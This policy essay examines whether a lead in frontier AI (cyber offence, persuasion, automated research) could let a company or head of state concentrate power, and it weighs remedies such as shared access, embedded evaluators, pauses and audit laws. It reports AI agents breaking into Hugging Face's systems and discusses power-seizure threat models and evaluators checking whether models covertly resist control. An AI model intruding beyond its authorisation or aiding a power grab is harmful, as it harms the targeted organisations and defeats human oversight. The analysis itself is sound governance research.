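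OpenAI almost caught up within a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported three. But by then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

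Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead. The two models came out within weeks of each other, but the gap between them equals four or five months of normal progress.

A lead of a few months can matter a great deal in cyber capabilities. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model seven months ahead could handle tasks 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, though AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more to test them on.

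The test on the simulated network also shows how compute adds to the advantage of a better model. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which describes the test, compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. Its abstract reports that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computation spent on an attempt, with no sign of levelling off, which means that each tenfold increase in computation improved performance by about the same amount. An actor with more chips can therefore get further than others with a model that everyone has.

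AISI's 32-step network had weak security and no active defenders, so AISI built a harder one, Zero Energy, with design help from the US security company SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the protected part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the counts at 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, about two months after it released GPT-5.6 Sol publicly in July.

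The attack was also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.4 hours and $168, so $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. Most organisations could afford such an attack, but they could not get the version of the model that AISI tested, which had its safeguards switched off.

But the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No human or AI security team was watching the network and responding. AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than intended. Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real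 ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Defenders may not need the best model to protect themselves. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that British government teams that used AI to look for flaws in their own code found that how they organised the work mattered more than which model they chose. With the right setup, many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. If so, an organisation that is a few months behind can still find many of its weaknesses before an attacker does, though it also needs people to fix them.

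A lead in AI can give a large advantage in hacking, at least against networks that nobody is actively defending. There is much less evidence that this advantage gives power over a country. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. All three institutions continued to govern. An attacker who breaks into an institution can steal its secrets or disrupt its work, but does not gain authority over its staff.

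### Would a better persuader win political power?

Persuasion matters more directly to political power, because it can secure cooperation without force. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

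AI changed people's attitudes by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table compares this with the human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in attitudes | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues given a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
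| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool based on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Everyone except the ordinary online workers could win prizes of up to £1,000, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

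In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. A lasting political advantage would probably require repeated conversations, and nobody has yet tested whether their effects accumulate.

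Mass persuasion by AI would also require people willing to take part. Human canvassers would need about 233,000 hours to hold a million 14-minute conversations. AI could do their part cheaply, but a million people would still have to spend 14 minutes each, and these participants were paid to do so. The effect also came from written chats between strangers, so it may not carry over to someone arguing with a trusted friend.

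Hackenburg and colleagues mainly compared AI with people, so their experiments provide less evidence about how much advantage the best AI gives over a slightly worse one. A party with AI might have a large advantage over a party without it and almost none over a party whose model was six months older. If persuasion depends mostly on the amount of information, an older model that writes just as fast could be nearly as persuasive. But the choice of model made some difference, since Claude Opus 4.6 was the most persuasive throughout.

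Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every party had the same model, its developer could gain influence by deciding which positions the model would or wouldn't argue for. They also say AI could spread power, because cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with rich opponents. Which effect is larger depends on who can use the models and on what terms.

### Military and political power

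There is little public evidence on whether better AI has given one army or political leader a decisive advantage. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that Claude supported US military operations in Iran, but not how much difference it made. We would need to compare similar operations with and without the model to find out, and armed forces rarely publish the information this requires. Weapons design alone is also a poor guide to military strength, since someone has to test the weapons, manufacture them in large numbers and train people to use them.

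Companies and governments each have only part of what they would need to gain power over others. Segal notes that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government planned to spend about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in 2025. The companies have the models and most of the expertise, while the government has soldiers, police, courts and the legal right to use them. When the Commerce Department sent its letter in June 2026, Anthropic shut off its two best models for everyone.

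That episode suggests that a government can still overrule a leading AI company, at least while the company's advantage is modest. In China, Segal writes, the Communist Party clearly controls the technology companies. Exclusive access is therefore more dangerous in the hands of a head of state, who already has forces and legal authority, than of a chief executive, who would have to acquire both. A chief executive who worked closely with a head of state would be more dangerous than one without that support.

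Power can concentrate gradually even without AI. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the 20th century but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Davidson uses it as his main example of an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually takes over the courts and the legislature. These struggles usually have many reversals, and better strategic advice from AI could help a leader win more often. Nobody has measured how much it would help, and opponents with similar advice could cancel out the leader's advantage.

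### Does power come from having the best AI or from using it widely?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise when they spread a general-purpose technology through many industries. He doubts that inventing a technology first makes a country powerful. In the late 19th century, Germany led in advanced industries such as chemicals, but the United States overtook its rivals in productivity because it spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and had more engineers who could use it.

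By this argument, a country with the second-best AI in every office and factory could become stronger than one whose best model served only a few companies. Segal reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that adoption will matter at least as much as invention. Restricting access would then also hurt the leading country, because people across its own economy would learn less from the technology.

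Ding's theory explains economic power over decades, but it explains less about activities that need only a small organisation. An intelligence agency can use a better model to break into networks, and a president can use one to get better political advice, without waiting for factories across the country to adopt AI. A country can also only spread technology it can get. If the leading countries stopped selling or publishing good models, the others would have to spread much weaker ones.

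In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument that what an AI system can do may grow faster than its owner's power to change the world with it. Organisations have to redesign their work before they benefit from a new technology, and with electricity this took factories decades. Companies and regulators are also cautious where mistakes could be dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think political and regulatory limits could slow deployment considerably, even if AI research began to accelerate by itself.

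Most ordinary businesses have so far reported no effect from AI on productivity or employment, which fits the view that deployment is slow. AI companies fit that view much less well, since Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in little more than a year. A small, skilled and determined organisation can adopt AI much faster than an economy can. Slow deployment therefore protects society best against plans that need many organisations to change, such as automating an army, and least against plans that a developer can carry out on its own servers.

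Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment is some evidence against this, since participants gave up money. But they could lose at most £1, which went to a respected charity, and persuading an officer to risk prison by joining a coup is a very different task.

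### Could rivals stop the leader in time?

Rivals could act before a leader had turned its advantage into power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the rival's project. It might start with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, attack data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. States that expect sabotage have little reason to try for sole control.

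Rivals could use sabotage to stop a leader only if they noticed its progress in time. Large data centres are easy to see, but progress in algorithms is not, and a developer can hide what its internal models can do. States would also have to agree roughly on how much progress is too much. Otherwise, one might attack a project that another considered harmless. A leader that expected sabotage would try to protect its data centres or disperse its work, which could make its rivals more suspicious.

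Deterrence between states also does little to protect people inside the leading state. If a president or an AI executive used exclusive access against his own country's institutions, a foreign government might not notice or mind. A foreign threat could even help him. Forethought worries most about governments merging AI projects or rushing AI into the armed forces, and it expects fear of a rival to be one of the main reasons they would do so.

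Less dramatic responses may be more useful. Rivals can copy the model, repair their software, form alliances or refuse to supply chips. At home, courts can block a leader, legislators can withhold money and employees can tell the public or refuse to help. OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month, which shows how a rival can end a lead without attacking anyone. This example is less relevant if the leader never announces its model.

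### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was once the only country with a weapon that could destroy a city. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, sooner than American intelligence had expected. The Soviets had run a large state programme and received secret designs from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb.

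During those four years, the monopoly gave the United States influence. It reassured Western European governments that feared a Soviet attack, and it helped make the United States the obvious leader of NATO, founded in April 1949. But the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, Communists took over Czechoslovakia in 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin later that year. The United States sent bombers to Britain during the blockade but supplied the city by airlift.

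The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not bring domination. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and could not have been sure of defeating the Soviet army in Europe with them. An unprovoked attack would also have been very hard to justify to Americans and their allies. Some people argued for a preventive war, but President Truman rejected the idea. The monopoly ended before anyone could show what a larger arsenal would have achieved.

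The comparison fails in several respects, and they do not all point the same way:

- An atomic bomb does not help its owner design the next one, but an AI system might. An AI lead could therefore grow while rivals were trying to close it.
- A bomb is useful mainly as a threat or in war. An AI system can also write laws, run factories, persuade voters and break into computers, often without anyone knowing who did it.
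- The monopoly gave the United States power over other countries. It is no guide to whether a president or a company could use a technology to take over its own country.
- A bomb needs rare materials and special factories, while a thief can copy a model's parameters like any other file. Followers in AI have usually been months behind, so a lead might end much sooner than the nuclear one did.

A lead of a few months may also allow more progress than it allowed the United States in the 1940s. If AI made technological progress ten times as fast, the leader could make four years' worth of progress in less than five months. But politicians, soldiers and voters would not become ten times as fast, so the leader would have to win them over, and they would have to resist, within those same five months.

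### Which route leaves more time to resist?

A gradual lead gives the leader years to build factories, supply the government, influence laws and make customers dependent, but it also gives opponents time to copy its technology, pass laws, bring court cases and vote. Neither side can be sure of winning. Opponents may react too late because each step looks reasonable by itself, such as when an army buys the best available system from the only company that sells it.

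With a sudden lead, many of these activities would take too long. The developer in the earlier example, which speeds up tenfold for six months, is further ahead than usual for ten months. That is enough time for thousands of 15-hour computer operations or an election campaign, but not to build a chip factory, and probably not to equip an army, unless robots were already doing most of the world's manufacturing. A leader in this position would have to rely on digital means or on people and forces that already obeyed it.

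Rivals would have just as little time to respond. Legislatures can take months to pass a law and a court case can take years, though a few responses are faster. A government can order a company to shut down a model within a day, and an electricity supplier can cut off a data centre in minutes, if somebody knows there is a reason to. So a sudden lead is most dangerous if it is secret and the person who benefits from it controls the institutions that would have to respond.

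The two routes could also work together. In Forethought's scenario, someone takes over automated armed forces. A state would first have to buy those forces, which would probably take years, and perhaps nobody would be especially powerful during that time. Someone who then gained a sudden lead in hacking could seize them. Gradual decisions about where to use AI can therefore determine how much power a later capability gap gives.

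### How could an advantage become hard to reverse?

A lead in AI ends when others catch up, so to keep its power, the leader has to exchange the lead for something that lasts longer. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949, but NATO, which it had helped found earlier that year, still exists. An AI leader might similarly use a short lead to win control of a government, sign long contracts or acquire land, factories and chips. It would then matter less if a rival produced an equally good model.

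The leader could also try to make its lead last. Forethought mentions buying up chips, lobbying for rules that restrict competitors and sabotaging rival projects. All three would hold rivals back, and more chips would also let the leader train and run better systems.

Dependence is harder to undo than an ordinary market lead. Suppose a government replaces half its officials with one company's AI systems and then wants to change supplier. If the former officials have found other work and the new supplier's systems cannot do the job, the government has to stay with its current supplier or stop providing the services those officials once ran. It could avoid this by keeping some trained staff and buying from more than one company, but both cost money every year and help only in a crisis.

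Automation could also make rulers less dependent on the public. Governments funded by oil often become less accountable than those that depend on taxes from citizens, and Forethought expects a similar effect if a government can live on taxes from AI companies. Citizens could still vote or protest, but a strike would do little damage if machines did the work. Automation could also let rulers enforce laws that had gone unused for lack of staff, and use them selectively against opponents.

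After seizing power, a ruler could replace even the people who had helped. AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals after the ruler's death.

None of this would necessarily be permanent. Opponents could discover flaws in an automated army, and a ruler who relied on AI systems would have to be right about what they would do. For less extreme cases, Sienicki and Sienicki's test is whether people who have delegated a great deal to AI can still make the important decisions, replace the systems and change the rules. If they can, they have not lost control for good. By that test, governments and companies could still reverse their use of AI in 2026. Reversing it would become harder if they got rid of the people who could do the work without AI, and if only one supplier remained.

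## What could narrow the gap, and at what cost?

A government that wants to change suppliers needs a second supplier whose models are nearly as good. Several proposals would help create one or give more people access to existing models, while others would slow the leader down. Inspections and rules on internal use don't change the gap much, but they make it harder for a leader to exploit the gap in secret.

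### Sharing strong models with several institutions

Forethought argues that no single actor should have exclusive access to a dangerous ability, even when the public cannot safely have it. Its recommendations differ by ability:

- Developers should share general reasoning and strategic advice widely. If public release is too risky, then board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments should still have access.
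- Employees and auditors should both be able to use a company's best models for AI research, so that nobody can secretly tamper with the next model.
- Cyber abilities should go first to the people who protect critical systems, while several parties check that they repair the flaws they find.
- Few people should have military abilities, but several government bodies should oversee them.

Suppose a president uses the best model to look for loopholes in the constitution. If the opposition and the courts have the same model, they can find the loopholes too and prepare for them. Shared access helps against both a gradual and a sudden lead, but delays in access matter more if the lead is sudden. If AI progress is ten times as fast as normal, an institution that gets each model three months late is two and a half years of normal progress behind.

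Every additional institution with access could misuse the model or let someone steal it. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* also recommends broad sharing, but warns that spreading powerful abilities widely is itself risky. Glasswing and Daybreak already do part of this by giving cyber abilities to defenders first, but they mainly serve companies, security teams and government agencies, and do little for legislators or opposition parties.

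### Open weights and a public research commons

Publishing a model's weights gives users access that nobody can withdraw, but it also lets them remove the model's safeguards. Open weights have helped most of the world stay within months of the frontier. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) doubt that this will last, because they expect security agencies to oppose publication once open models become dangerous enough. That would let the gap grow. They add that some licences restrict use. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military uses.

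In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a public research commons funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. It would give researchers from many institutions large amounts of compute and access to the best models. Konwinski takes the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and does not argue for unconditional openness, but he objects that a few private companies now decide who can do frontier research. He cites, for example, an Anthropic policy that could secretly make answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained.

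Konwinski compares the commons to the open protocols behind the internet. But anyone could adopt those protocols cheaply, whereas a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. He accepts that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets and hopes that scarcity will lead its researchers to methods the companies overlook. If they published those methods, followers could catch up faster with a company whose lead had grown gradually. The methods would help followers much less against a company whose automated research had suddenly accelerated, because that company could use them on far more chips. Researchers at a meeting called Open Frontier resolved to build the commons, but it was still a plan when Konwinski wrote.

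### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht suggests that US allies offer American companies cheap or guaranteed electricity for new data centres. In return, the companies would promise by contract to give the host country permanent access to their frontier models. If a company broke its promise, the host could cut off the power, leaving the company with an expensive data centre it couldn't use. If the US government tried to restrict access, the company would have a strong reason to lobby against the restriction.

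The host would have to pay for the subsidy and protect the data centre from spies, and it would still depend on American models. A contract might not help much against a legal order like the Commerce Department's in June 2026. The proposal could reduce a country's disadvantage if the lead grew gradually, but it would do little about a sudden lead unless the contract also covered models that the company used only internally. Leicht is optimistic that companies would agree to such deals, though he doesn't point to any existing ones.

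### A joint project by middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues want countries other than the United States and China to build frontier models together and share the cost. They project that the computing cluster for a leading model will cost $20.6 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. If ten countries split that equally, each would pay about $2 billion.

They compare four ways for such a country to get strong AI. It could import closed models and risk losing access, or adopt open ones and stay behind the frontier. A national champion would give it more independence but would be expensive and would probably also lag the frontier. They conclude that only a joint project with other countries could be competitive, independent and affordable, and cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

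The European Union's planned "gigafactories" would provide at least 500,000 AI chips by 2027. OpenAI already used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so even with newer chips, the project would probably start well behind. Abecassis and colleagues also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China, but the project would have to persuade many of them to leave well-paid jobs elsewhere. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that keeping up would probably take much more investment, and they hope to save money by choosing promising methods that need less compute.

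A joint project could become an independent supplier, which would weaken the hold that a company pulling ahead gradually has over its customers. It would take years to build, so it could respond to a sudden lead only if it already had strong models and chips. It would also add another competitor to the race and another set of model weights that someone could steal.

### Rules for models that companies use internally

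Forethought wants developers to disclose what their internal models can do, who uses them, for what purpose and with how much compute. Legislators and independent auditors should still get this information when publishing it would be dangerous. Developers should also log how people use models that lack safeguards, or require several people to approve access to them, and these controls should bind even the chief executive.

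Disclosure rules matter most for a sudden lead, because the model that speeds up research may never go on sale. Disclosure weakens the leader's position by showing rivals what is possible, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did. This is partly a benefit for anyone worried about concentrated power.

The Trump administration's voluntary framework for reviewing new models seems to include a limit of this kind. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers would keep a submitted model in a secure environment, with limited access for their own staff, during a review of up to 30 days. This would reduce the head start that staff gain while the public waits. But officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were almost ready for launch, so a company could use a model internally for months before the limit applied.

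The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. This may spare smaller developers some work, but they worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Both effects are hard to assess because the administration has kept the rules private.

### Putting outside evaluators inside the companies

Developers used to let outsiders test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems that arise while a company is training the model or using it internally. One such problem emerged in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

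In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, one security expert doubts that a team of six can examine a whole frontier developer. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

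OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models covertly resist control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

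This is less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

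*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but doesn't think it fulfils Altman's pledge.

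A more basic limitation is that these evaluators mostly check whether models act against their developers, so a model that faithfully helped an executive seize power could pass. To catch the executive, evaluators would also have to examine who was using the model and for what. Evaluators who learn how capable an internal model is might still warn outsiders of a sudden lead. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programmes may achieve little if companies ignore the findings.

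### What happens if the leader slows down?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. It could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work but is continuing smaller-scale research.

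Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a leader is four months ahead and pauses for six weeks, its lead falls to about two and a half months. If it is only one month ahead, it ends up two weeks behind, and another company takes first place. That company may be less careful or more willing to use its position against others.

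Six weeks of normal progress adds about 1.6 points on the ECI, and Anthropic's lead in June was only one point. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The delay may therefore weaken Anthropic's position, though its smaller-scale research should make up for part of the loss.

A pause in releases can widen the gap between an AI company and the public. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. If its employees keep using those models, the gap between Anthropic and its customers could grow even while the gap between Anthropic and Google shrinks.

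### A speed limit on automated research

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period before a newly trained frontier model can be used to develop later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes principles for a law that would apply to every frontier developer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says they include an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, for much more capable models. Safety research would be exempt.

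A fixed wait hardly affects slow research but can greatly slow an intelligence explosion. The table assumes that work on the next model cannot start until the wait is over.

| Time needed to develop the next model | Total with a 14-day wait | Total with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 270 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 97 days |

If AI cut development time from 180 days to 7, a company without a wait could produce new models about 26 times as fast as before. With a 90-day wait, the speedup would be less than threefold. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes Anthropic's version as a "control rod", like those that regulate a nuclear reactor.

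The real delay would be shorter, because developers could continue their research with older models. They might also split one large improvement into several small ones, so that none counted as a much more capable model. The rule would have to cover customers as well as developers, or a rival could buy the new model and use it for research that its developer was not yet allowed to do.

If the limit works, it narrows a sudden gap without changing who leads, because a developer four months behind has less to catch up on when progress is slower.

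### Can the leaders slow down together?

If AI companies slowed down together, none would have to give up its place. But competition law normally protects customers from rivals that agree to restrict what they sell. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a case accusing the companies of already making such an agreement, at their subscribers' expense. AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026) call this "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

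AI companies that agree on how fast to develop could also protect themselves from newcomers, so it is reasonable to suspect that such agreements would concentrate power. A public authority that set the speed limit would reduce this danger, but it would then have considerable power itself.

A slowdown that covered only American companies would first narrow their lead over China, which Amodei thinks is rarely longer than 6 to 12 months, and could then reverse it. He therefore wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first.

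Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making advanced AI safe could take many years, far longer than the United States could wait without losing its lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

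OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. In September, the leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord on policing themselves. But *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reported that by 2 December there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". Anthropic had therefore begun its delay without a binding agreement that its rivals would do the same.

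### Audit laws

Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply. In his proposal, frontier developers would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. The federal law would set a minimum standard, so states could still enforce stricter audit laws, such as Illinois SB 315.

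The power to block companies from using their models internally could stop one from suddenly pulling ahead, which a law limited to released models could not do. But David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that large companies can afford such rules more easily than small ones. A $5 million audit takes 5% of a company's revenue if it brings in $100 million, but only 0.01% if it brings in $50 billion. Audit laws could therefore help large companies gradually extend their lead.

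Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which answers part of this objection. But a newcomer would still have to pay to comply once it got close enough to compete with the leaders. Safety advocates reply that some smaller models also need oversight, particularly if people can download them and remove the safeguards.

A regulator that can block models could abuse that power or let the companies it supervises influence its decisions. For instance, officials could approve a friendly company's model and delay a critic's. Published standards, a right of appeal and oversight by the legislature would make this harder. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would put a civilian agency in charge. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligent AI.

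Governments can also use existing laws. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in and dozens of other incidents, according to ITPro. A lawsuit can punish a company and discourage others, but it comes after the harm and may take too long to stop a company from suddenly pulling ahead.

### Who should get a model that is good at hacking?

Deciding who should get access is hardest when a model is strong in cyber offence. Suppose a developer's model can take over an undefended network for about $170, roughly what a run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost in AISI's test.

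If the developer releases a frontier model to everyone without safeguards, nobody has to trust the developer to choose the right users. Hospitals, small companies and foreign governments can all check their own systems without asking permission, and independent researchers can study the model and find mistakes its developer missed. Leicht adds that wide access helps people discover how to use AI productively, which is difficult if only a few large companies may try.

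But equal access to the model would not give attackers and defenders an equal chance. A criminal group with $100,000 could also make nearly 600 attempts to break into other people's networks, and only a few would need to succeed. A hospital with the same model might find its weaknesses just as quickly but still need weeks to repair them, especially if it had few security staff.

If the developer gives the model only to selected defenders, they can repair widely used software before criminals have the same tool. The repairs also protect people outside the group, as they did in Project Glasswing. But excluded organisations have to rely on the selected defenders to fix what matters to them. With each new model, the developer and the government can favour allies, leave out competitors or keep some flaws for their own attacks.

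In a staged release, the developer offers everyone the model's general abilities but gives its cyber abilities to defenders first, then to more people as defenders repair their systems. How long this protects anyone depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up, which took four to seven months in AISI's tests. Once attackers can download a similar model, restricting the original mainly hinders honest users. Kimi K3's weak results suggest that the largest recent advances may take longer to match, so the right length of restriction could differ between models.

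The first stage of a staged release should have a published end date, which officials could extend only if they explained why. More than one institution should choose the early users, and someone independent should check what those users do with the flaws they find. Without such conditions, staged release can turn into permanent restriction, as may be happening with the cyber abilities of Mythos-class models.

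### Would a single government-run project be safer?

Some people want the United States to combine its frontier AI work into one project. This would leave fewer buildings and employees to protect from spies. The project could also slow down for safety reasons without losing customers to another American company.

Merging companies' AI work into a single project would not necessarily make it secure. The Manhattan Project worked under military guard, but Klaus Fuchs still gave its designs to the Soviet Union. A government could also require several companies to adopt the same protections. Anthropic already trains sensitive models on isolated computers, according to UA.News. Preventing theft is a weak reason for a merger unless separate companies cannot meet the necessary security standard.

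The merger would also remove rivals that could check the project. Several developers with similar models can test one another's systems and offer the government a choice of supplier. A single project would have less reason to share its best models, and Forethought warns that outsiders might not know enough to audit them. A president who controlled the project would have exclusive access to the best AI. Forethought therefore advises against centralisation unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

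If a government merged its projects anyway, it could divide control over the combined project, for example by giving independent board members a veto and sharing the models with the legislature. Forethought also mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against other countries without each other's consent. A similar agreement could give allies a say in how a central AI project used its models, if they could enforce it.

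### Which measures work against which route?

| Measure | Gradual lead | Sudden lead | Main cost | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing with several institutions | Helps | Helps if it starts early | More chances for misuse and theft | Partly in use, mainly for cyber defence |
| Open weights | Helps | Little effect | No way to withdraw a dangerous model | In use, mostly behind the frontier |
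| Research commons | Helps somewhat | Little effect | Compute and staff | Planned |
| Data centres for access | Helps the host country | Little effect | Subsidies and continued dependence | Proposed |
| Multinational project | Helps after some years | Helps only if already running | Tens of billions of dollars | Proposed |
| Rules on internal models | Helps somewhat | Helps | Slower research, exposed secrets | Voluntary and partly secret |
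| Embedded evaluators | Little effect | May give early warning | Staff time and security risks | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Pause by the leader alone | Narrows or reverses it | Delays it, or lets a rival start first | Lost income and position | Anthropic, at least six weeks |
| Coordinated slowing | Lets outsiders catch up | Helps | Later benefits, risk of collusion | No binding agreement |
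| Audit laws with power to block | May strengthen it | Helps if internal use is covered | Fixed costs and a powerful regulator | No new federal law |
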